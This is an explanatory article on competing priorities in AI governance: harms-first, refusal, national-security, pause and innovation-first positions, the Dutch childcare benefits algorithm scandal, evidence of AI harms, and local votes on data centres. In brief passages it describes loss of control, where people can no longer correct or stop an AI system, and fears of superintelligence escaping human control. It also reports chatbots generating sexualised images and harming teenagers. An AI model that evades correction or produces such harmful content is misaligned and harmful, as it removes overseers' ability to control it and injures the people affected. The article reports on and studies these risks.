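# Competing priorities in AI governance: present harms, national security, and calls to pause or refuse AI

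## What are the sides in the argument over AI governance?

AI governance means the rules under which people build, sell and use artificial intelligence, including laws, technical standards, treaties and AI companies' own policies. Much of it is still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers come from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

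People who want AI governed disagree about what governance should do first. Some would start with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems. Others would start by protecting their country against its rivals, or by halting the training of the most powerful systems. Still others reject particular systems under any rules. Many influential people think most restrictions would do more harm than good.

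### Why the aims compete

Legislatures have limited time to consider bills, and agencies have a limited number of engineers. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models, would need substantially more money and talent to do that job well. An engineer there who spends a month testing models for hacking ability can't spend that month looking for bias in hiring software.

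Governance measures also conflict with each other. The clearest case is export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, models or computing power. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* describes a dispute over them among American conservatives. Controls may give the United States leverage over who develops the most advanced AI, but they also stop American firms from profiting from foreign demand for computing power, so a government that wants both security and sales has to give up some of one.

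Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder for those who fear a catastrophe, because they have to ask for action before it happens, while those who put present harms first can point to people whom AI has already hurt.

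### Four terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law has to set a threshold for which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) object that this equates computing scale with danger and ignores how people use the system.

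**Superintelligence** is AI that surpasses people in nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses the word both for a system better than the brightest human minds in every domain and for one that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting a ban. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

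**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that people have no clear way to regain control. They also describe a passive version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose their own authority, even though no system escapes or rebels.

The developer of an **open-weight model** lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer may keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

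### The published maps

Several writers have mapped the debate. Their maps differ mainly because each sorts people by something else.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) sort people in the debate by the vocabulary they use. The doomsayers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, talk about "safety" and fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The reformers, such as Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, talk about ethics or integrity and campaign against prejudice built into software. The warriors, among them Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, talk about competitiveness and security. This is an opinion essay that provides no counts and no rule for classifying doubtful cases. Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers, and they discredit the doomsayers partly by pointing to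 their associates, which has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They also group people who fear Chinese power with investors who simply want fewer rules, calling both warriors.

Oldenburg and Papyshev read more closely and more narrowly. They took one text for each of three camps: *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence will destroy humanity; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group that puts marginalised communities first, issued in 2022. They compared the three on four dimensions:

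- the future that each text hopes for or dreads
- its view of the present social order, including who wins and who loses
- the part it gives to science and technology
- how much room it leaves for human choice

MIRI wants a global "off switch", Andreessen wants markets left alone, and DAIR wants communities to share in research and to be free to reject its products. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails. That reading is strained for DAIR, which explicitly rejects determinism; Oldenburg and Papyshev infer it from DAIR's account of entrenched power. Their sample is a larger weakness, because MIRI holds an extreme position among people who worry about catastrophe, many of whom want much less than a halt, and none of the texts represents the national security position. They themselves call the result a snapshot.

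Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three doctrines based on their forecasts. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and the replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic or political order. They cite many experts' own statements, more than the other essayists do. But the replacement doctrine is a catch-all that includes both people who expect almost no unemployment and people who expect almost total unemployment, and the harms listed under it do not include discrimination. Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so those two have a stake in which doctrine readers find most plausible.

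Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project (2026) in August, describes two narratives. In the safety narrative, AI development should slow down under global rules. In the race narrative, it should speed up to beat China. He thinks the two came into conflict that summer. In a June 2 executive order, the Trump administration praised light regulation and also asked companies to show the government certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

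Mueller identifies the contradiction well, but he leaves out the camp concerned with present harms. He also says the safety side fears an "omnipotent life form", which many of its members would not recognise as their view. He calls the market-led account he prefers "less ideological".

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen looks for communities with shared beliefs, events and funders. He finds an AI safety tribe, an ethics and bias tribe, and the accelerationists, whose outlook carried over into a "Tech Right" that now competes with populist Trump supporters for influence in the White House. He discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. His most useful point is that China hawks should not count as a tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington says "beat China" and uses it to argue for opposite policies, including both stricter limits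 on chip exports and freer sales. That is a good reason not to treat national security as a community, but a weaker reason not to treat it as a priority, since a person can rank it first without belonging to a community.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and traced who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, so the split between safety and ethics is real, at least among academics. It is less sharp than that figure suggests, however, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. The study could not have found a third camp, because it searched only for two, and officials, campaigners and company lobbyists seldom publish at such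 conferences.

Evidence on who holds which views is fairly limited. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project that is still collecting data, says that no public resource yet shows where the main American actors stand on critical issues.

### Four positions, by what comes first

Legislators have limited time, so this section groups the sides into four positions by what each wants done first.

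| Position | Feared outcome | Expected course of AI | First measure wanted | Typical holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms-first | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and abuse through fake images become routine | Systems much like today's spread through policing, hiring and public services | Enforceable duties on those who make and use AI now | Algorithmic Justice League; researchers on fairness and accountability |
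| Refusal | A harmful system settles in and people come to accept it | Any course; the objection does not depend on future capability | Freedom to decline to build, buy, use or host the system | DAIR; parts of the left-leaning opposition to AI |
| National-security-first | A rival state or an attacker gains the upper hand | Rapid gains that turn into military, cyber and economic power | Export controls; security tests of frontier models | Defence and intelligence officials; China hawks; Eric Schmidt |
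| Pause | People lose control of superintelligence, and humanity may die out | Superintelligence, perhaps soon, with no reliable way to control it | A halt to training the most capable systems, for a time or for good | MIRI; ControlAI |

The harms-first and refusal positions often share supporters but differ on remedies. A harms-first campaigner may accept a face-recognition system after an audit and a change in the law, while a refuser would still reject it. Pacing is close to the pause position, but it means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Many who support pacing would oppose a halt.

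### The innovation-first position

The innovation-first position opposes parts of all four. Its adherents hold that fast development with few restrictions brings the best results. Andreessen's manifesto is its best-known statement. In the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He argues that markets show what works and so benefit people we will never meet. In this account, entrepreneurs are heroes, regulators hold them back, and critics are often called "Luddites".

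According to UnHerd (2025), Andreessen has an answer to each common fear about AI. He calls the idea that AI might kill humanity a "category error", since AI is only mathematics and code, and he attributes complaints about harmful outputs to "thought police". He says productivity growth will take care of jobs, and cheap technology will reach everyone and so reduce inequality. The first answer is the weakest, because code can do damage without being alive. Frazier, who favours rapid deployment himself, cites tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which two models from spring 2026 proved capable of helping an unsophisticated attacker carry out extensive cyberattacks.

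Better arguments for the position are that delay makes treatments and discoveries arrive later, and that safety rules can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape regulation to their own advantage. Schneier and Sanders, who do not share Andreessen's politics, made a similar complaint in 2023 about rules that the heads of OpenAI and Meta then favoured. They argued that compliance would be expensive and that start-ups would suffer most. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, sees the main divide in the whole debate as between those who expect new rules to protect society and those who expect them to protect established companies.

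In politics, Justen names Andreessen and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as the leading figures. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold federal funds. This was an attempt at preemption, which means using a federal law or order to override state laws on the same subject. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) think the order clarified the alignments within both parties.

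Advocates increasingly rely on the race argument, the claim that one country or company cannot safely slow down because a rival would take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz has said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. The administration has been less consistent. Frazier reports that by May 2026 the White House was considering reviewing models before release, which one senior official compared to the approval of new drugs.

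### People who hold two positions

These labels fit demands better than they fit people or companies. Anthropic is the standard example. Senior staff left OpenAI to found it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety, and it now builds frontier models itself. Justen finds the safety camp divided between those who call the company a hypocrite and those who see it as a cautious competitor that might set a better standard. Mueller points out that Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips, and contrasts this with a July 2026 letter calling for an international effort to pace AI development, which could hardly work without China. He says Anthropic signed the letter, but also describes the signatories as 1,324 employees of AI companies, whose views may differ from their employers'.

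In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but none of them stopped building AI. Two years later OpenAI urged the US government to adopt an AI plan that would "strengthen American national security". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that filing as evidence of how far the industry had adopted security language. This behaviour reflects both strategy and sincere doubt. Amadori and colleagues found that many experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

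Party labels do little to identify the sides. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp of religious and populist sceptics who worry about jobs, children and the power of a small elite, and a left-wing campaigner focused on present harms could share many of those worries. Positions also change over time. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a critique of the industry focused on present harms, says that companies that called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 later showed their "true colors". Some individuals have changed their positions even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the demand to shut AI development down, argued around 1998 that humanity should move as fast as possible towards the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own.

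## Why do some put harms already happening first?

The harms-first position starts from people whom AI has already hurt. Its argument has four steps:

1. Researchers, journalists and courts have documented the injuries, so the case does not depend on a forecast.
2. The injuries fall mostly on people with little money or power, who struggle to contest them.
3. Identifiable companies and public agencies cause them.
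4. Legislators and judges already have tools that can reduce them.

Anyone who accepts these steps has a reason to act now, whatever they expect of superintelligence. To conclude that present harms should come before everything else, they must also believe that harm that is certain and fixable should take priority over harm that is uncertain but possibly far larger.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend that belief in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They object to the common argument that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all future generations, outweighs anything that happens to people today. Such probabilities, they point out, come from polling experts, not from repeated trials like the odds of a coin flip. They also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply cancel out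 a violation of someone's basic rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously and object only to making AGI the sole focus.

Their criticism of the arithmetic is fair, but it doesn't apply to everyone who fears a catastrophe. A person who thinks AI might kill people alive today can worry about that without adding up future lives. Governments also often have to act on expert judgement about events that have never happened.

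### How the argument developed

The argument grew out of measurements. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. People could see the problem without a theory about future AI, and the companies could check whether they had fixed it.

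In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the language models that now power chatbots. They described these models as programs that string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. They warned that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the web, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google, Gebru's employer, had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove her name. She left in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. A year later she founded DAIR, which also defends people's freedom to refuse AI.

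The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, moved from studying bias towards criticising the power of a few large technology companies. AlgorithmWatch now investigates discrimination by algorithms, the spread of data centres in Europe and the conditions of workers who train AI. Older civil rights and human rights organisations now work on AI too, often because automated systems came into use in fields they already covered, such as policing or welfare.

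The research that supports this movement still has its own subject matter. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition or the lack of ways to challenge an automated decision. Ethics researchers mostly saw governance as a way to assign liability and hold people accountable, while safety researchers were more concerned with making systems technically reliable.

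### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Low-income households can receive up to 96% of their costs, and high earners 33.3%. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money.

From 2011 the government took a much harder line on suspected fraud, and in 2013 the tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" to check applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and on parliamentary documents, describes how it worked:

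1. Developers compared past applications that were correct with ones that were not. The model used several dozen risk factors.
2. An application received one or more points for each factor it met, depending on the factor's weight. The total was its risk score.
3. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official.
4. The official, who could not see why the score was high, reviewed the application and could label it fraudulent.

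The model also included a self-learning algorithm, which changed how it worked as it processed more cases, without a programmer writing the changes. The model gave an application a higher score the more it resembled ones previously classified as inaccurate. If officials had been unfairly suspicious of some group in the past, the model could score that group's applications higher as a result.

One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A model that scores people differently for not being Dutch is sorting them by nationality, even if it ignores which other nationality they hold. The government was therefore wrong to tell Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. The Dutch magazine Linda reported that the finance ministry had confirmed that low income was also used as an indicator from at least March 2016, while a higher income lowered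 the score.

Officials themselves also searched by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Officials first stopped payments to the parents the model selected. They then asked for more evidence of entitlement but often would not say what was missing. They could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature on a childcare contract. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. This barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Poorer families had received larger benefits, so they often owed more.

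The authorities had a financial reason to continue, because they had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Others suffered mental illness or divorce. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

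The burden fell unequally. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. The institute's study appeared in September 2022 and covered 2014 to 2018, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The eightfold figure describes the benefits department's methods as a whole, so it does not measure the model's own effect.

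How much of the damage the model caused is unclear. Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the algorithm. Officials did not check every application with a high score, because they skipped those in which nothing had changed and those they had checked recently. A later Dutch study found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly than other applications they reviewed by hand. On this evidence, the model affected which applications officials checked, but the severity of the consequences of a mistake depended on the benefit rules. Removing the citizenship question would have made selection fairer, but it would not have protected a Dutch parent who forgot a signature from those rules.

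#### Redress

The government promised every parent wrongly accused of fraud at least €30,000. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers that the government gave the lower house of parliament in March, shows how slowly redress has gone:

- By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. About 60% of them received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400.
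- The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then. A little over €1.7 billion of that was compensation under the €30,000 scheme and the full assessments.
- A quick first test had rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised.
- Parents still had 8,703 objections open at the end of the year.
- Courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times.

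The 43,753 parents are victims of the affair as a whole, and nobody has published a count of how many the model alone harmed. The figure also excludes their children.

Many parents say the basic payment does not cover what they lost. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had claimed for further damage, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament. The ministry expects about 26,000 such claims. It says the committee that used to assess them would have needed another ten to twenty years. The ministry is therefore moving parents to faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In June the country's highest administrative court concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

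Some compensation may also have gone to the wrong people. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received it wrongly. The state secretary called this incorrect and incomplete, because postal records show only that the authorities sent a standard letter, not how a parent responded. Her objection is a good reason to doubt NRC's number, but it doesn't establish the correct one. She has refused to reassess the cases, partly to spare parents more uncertainty.

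The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still use similar AI systems to look for benefit fraud. Local campaigners and a 2023 investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that these systems appear to flag certain groups disproportionately. In the Netherlands, a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

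### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Dutch model was a fairly simple scoring system. Newer systems can generate images, hold conversations and do office work, and the evidence of harm varies a good deal between these uses.

The case for putting present harms first is strongest for sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of it in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better detection could explain some of that rise, but hardly all of it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many of the people shown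 had consented, but there would be a great many victims even if only a small fraction of the images were made without consent.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, can cause grave harm, but nobody knows how often. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, found that 72% of teenagers had tried one. Several families have sued chatbot makers after a teenager's suicide. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users came to more than a million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so this does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal.

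A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

Economists disagree most about jobs. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University analysed American payroll records. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

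Two other studies from 2025 found evidence to the contrary. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours.

These findings can all be true. If firms hire fewer beginners and keep their existing staff, the average worker will notice little while a graduate can't find a first job. But technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so part of the fall in employment among young workers may have nothing to do with AI. Job losses therefore give the harms-first position much weaker support than sexual images do.

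### What the legal tools can reach

The tools differ mainly in when they take effect and whom they bind.

A ban on a particular use applies before anyone is hurt and needs no proof of injury in each case. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several uses since February 2025, including inferring employees' emotions at work and building databases of faces by indiscriminately scraping the internet. From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Bans are clear, but they cover only the uses lawmakers have thought to name, and lawmakers added the December ban after such images had spread. Bans also work better against a company that offers a service to the public than against a person who runs an altered open-weight model at home.

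Amnesty International wants two bans that would have applied to the Dutch case. One would forbid using nationality, ethnicity or stand-ins for them to score people as possible criminals or fraudsters. The other would forbid the use of self-learning algorithms in decisions by public bodies that affect people's rights. The second ban is very broad, and could cover even a self-learning system that speeds up approvals without rejecting anyone.

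In an impact assessment, an organisation examines who a system might hurt before using it. The Dutch tax authorities made no such assessment of human rights before they used their model. The AI Act classes systems that public agencies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk rather than banning them. This brings duties on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The EU has delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay covers the kind of system that caused the Dutch scandal, although data protection and equality law still apply to it. An assessment also does little good if the agency can ignore what it finds, which is why Amnesty International wants assessments to be binding and to continue while a system is in use.

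Anti-discrimination law can apply to a harmful system even if no law mentions AI. After the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published its study, the Dutch tax authorities had to prove in each complaint that they had not discriminated. This helped parents, who would normally have had to produce the first evidence but could not inspect the model. But someone still has to complain, and people who do not know that a system has scored them have no reason to. Anti-discrimination law also does not help with harms that fall on everyone alike.

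Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, go ahead. She was suing over her son's death, and the judge treated the app as a product that could be defective. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The EU's revised product liability rules, which include software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination alone, so a family in the position of the Dutch parents would have to rely on a different law. The threat of damages may make a company more careful, but it has less effect on a public agency that pays with taxpayers' money.

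Labour rules, such as California's 2026 law on firing decisions, bind the employer regardless of who made the software. Such a rule can protect a worker from losing a job because of a faulty score, but it can't help a graduate whom the firm never hired. The Stanford economists' findings suggest that the problem is in hiring.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Critics of the harms-first position object that rules written after an injury come too late if nobody can undo the injury. The evidence cited for the position supports this objection. When members of the Dutch parliament asked how many parents had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number. A payment of €30,000 does not restore a marriage or a childhood, and a lawsuit does not bring back a child who has died. Someone who has seen a fake sexual image of herself spread online may never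 get every copy removed.

For people who fear losing control of AI, the decisive question is whether society could recover from the harm. A society can learn from one benefits scandal and prevent the next, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe, or claim compensation for it, if it killed everyone or left people unable to correct the systems that govern them.

Harms-first advocates can answer that many of their proposals are preventive. Bans and impact assessments apply before anyone is harmed. The Dutch government had warnings years before it acted, but no independent body had the power to make the tax authorities stop.

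Loi and colleagues go further and argue that accountability built now will also help later. They want today's decisions to create institutions that can cope with however AI develops. They also argue that neglecting present harms could itself lead to disaster, because human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and states that can't coordinate can't deal with threats to human survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend. They offer no evidence for that comparison and accept that the argument needs empirical research.

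The more modest claim about institutions has better support. Inspectors who can demand a company's records, staff who can test a model and courts that can order a system switched off would help against many kinds of danger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers already share an interest in transparency, sound benchmarks and better governance. Ethics researchers have developed audits and standard forms for documenting models, while safety researchers work on risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

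The overlap is much smaller in technical work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 59 papers that combined the concerns of both fields, and none dealt with making systems robust against attack. They used an AI model to sort the papers and checked part of its work by hand, so the exact count is uncertain. But an agency that is good at finding bias in welfare software will not necessarily know how to keep control of a system more capable than its staff.

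Timing also matters, because most of the tools described here apply once someone sells a system or uses it on people. A dangerous model might do damage while its developer is still training it, before it has any customers, and rules on uses would not cover it then. The institutions that harms-first advocates want could help against such a model only if legislators also gave them authority over development.

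## Why do some refuse AI systems outright?

Some people would reject an AI system even if it met every rule that harms-first advocates propose. Refusal means declining to build, buy, use or host an AI system because of what it does or whom it serves, whatever its future capabilities might be.

People who refuse an AI system outright object to what it is for, who owns it or what it consumes, and better safety engineering doesn't answer those objections. For example, a resident who doesn't want the police to track her movements will object even more to a face-recognition camera if engineers make it more accurate. Supporters of a pause are concerned with what future systems might do, and would let development resume once researchers had shown that the systems were safe.

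The word "moratorium" can describe a pause or a refusal, so it helps to ask what would end it. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, banned data centres permanently, with 88% in favour. According to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*, the ban stays until voters reverse it, so no discovery about AI safety would lift it automatically.

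### Consent and power

Much of the thinking behind refusal is older than today's AI and comes from arguments about research on people. In *R Words*, Tuck and Yang criticise academics who collect stories of pain and humiliation from colonised communities. They describe refusal "not just as a 'no'" but as a form of investigation that turns attention from the people researchers study to the institutions with power over them.

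The sociologist Ruha Benjamin made a related argument in 2016 about "informed refusal", the counterpart of informed consent. Consent means little if people can't say no, and she wanted institutions to provide a way to refuse so that vulnerable individuals did not have to confront authority alone. The Dutch parents had no such option, because they could not apply for childcare benefit without submitting to the tax authorities' checks.

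DAIR, the research group that Timnit Gebru founded, applies similar ideas to AI. Its short illustrated booklet, *Towards truly community-centered research*, sets out seven principles as questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as "What power structures is our work legitimizing?" DAIR wants people with first-hand experience of technology's harms to lead research on its ethics, and wants researchers to study the industry's decision makers. An earlier version, *Research philosophy*, also says that community members who help with a study should receive pay and recognition in the same way as researchers.

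These are mostly principles for doing research, and the booklet never uses the word "refuse", but Oldenburg and Papyshev read DAIR's philosophy as a vision of people turning down harmful systems even where engineers could build them. Their inference is fair, because Gebru complains in the booklet that people have come to see AI as "both inevitable and beyond our control", and anyone who rejects that view must think people can decline AI. But she also wants AI development that involves communities from the start, so DAIR doesn't reject all AI.

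A contributor to SUPERRR Lab's *Technological progress should not be pursued and facilitated at all costs* goes further, arguing that some technologies depend on destructive systems and can't help marginalised people while they serve those systems. The contributor claims a "right to review, revoke and refuse". This is a stronger position than asking for a say in decisions, since it would let people withdraw a system that is already running.

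The consent argument is hard to apply in practice because someone has to decide who speaks for a community. DAIR acknowledges this difficulty by asking researchers whom they listen to and whom they cannot reach. Residents of the same town may disagree, and those who refuse a system can deprive others of something they would have chosen.

### Human work and learning

Teachers who reject generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, often argue that students learn by doing the work themselves. A student may need to write an essay on the French Revolution even if the history teacher doesn't need another one. Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes, who teach writing at American universities, published a guide in 2024 that defends refusal as a considered professional choice. In 2025 Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the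 Netherlands, and their colleagues asked universities in an open letter to stop adopting AI uncritically.

Some experimental evidence supports their concern. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. But when the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers, largely avoided this loss.

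The trial supports teachers who keep ordinary chatbots out of homework, but it is weaker evidence for refusing every such tool, because a design change removed most of the harm. It also does not address other reasons writers and academics give for refusing AI. For example, someone who objects because a company trained its model on books without the authors' permission will still object if the model tutors well.

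#### The Hollywood writers' strike

Workers can also refuse AI to gain leverage in bargaining. AI was one of several issues when the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023. The writers feared that studios would have a chatbot produce a rough script and then pay a writer less to fix it.

The strike lasted 148 days, and members approved the resulting contract by a large majority. Under its terms:

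- A studio could not require a writer to use AI software.
- A writer could choose to use it if the studio agreed.
- Text produced by AI did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI.

The union won each writer the right to refuse to use AI software. This differs from rejecting the technology altogether, because writers who liked the software could still use it. The right lasted only as long as the contract, so the union would have to defend it in later negotiations. The contract did not ban training AI on members' scripts and left that dispute open.

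### What data centres cost their neighbours

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency and cloud storage have also increased demand for data centres. A town that rejects one is therefore not always rejecting AI.

The most common complaint is about electricity. If a utility has to build power plants and lines for a very large new customer, it may spread part of the cost across everyone's bills. Neighbours also worry about water for cooling, the loss of farmland and open land, and noise. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) describes residents' complaints about a constant low hum, like an air conditioner's.

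For some opponents the dispute is also about race and consent. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They wanted protection from its fumes and a say in whether such a facility was built near them. This is close to DAIR's argument about power, although many opponents of data centres have probably never heard of DAIR.

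### The local votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 of them for Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, and found that the side favouring limits won 40. Voters defeated 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed data centres, and approved 27 that limited or opposed them:

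| Type of approved measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, for example on large facilities only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirement for voter approval | 2 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 |

The single exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for large developments.

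Many news reports gave different figures, usually about 45 measures in total, with 33 restrictive ones passed. Those figures came from a polling firm's tracker, described in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* shows that 33 was the count early on the morning after the election, when five places had not reported any votes. The tracker also counted the defeat of a pro-data-centre proposal as a win for restriction. Ballotpedia's count is more useful because it came later and separates the types of measure.

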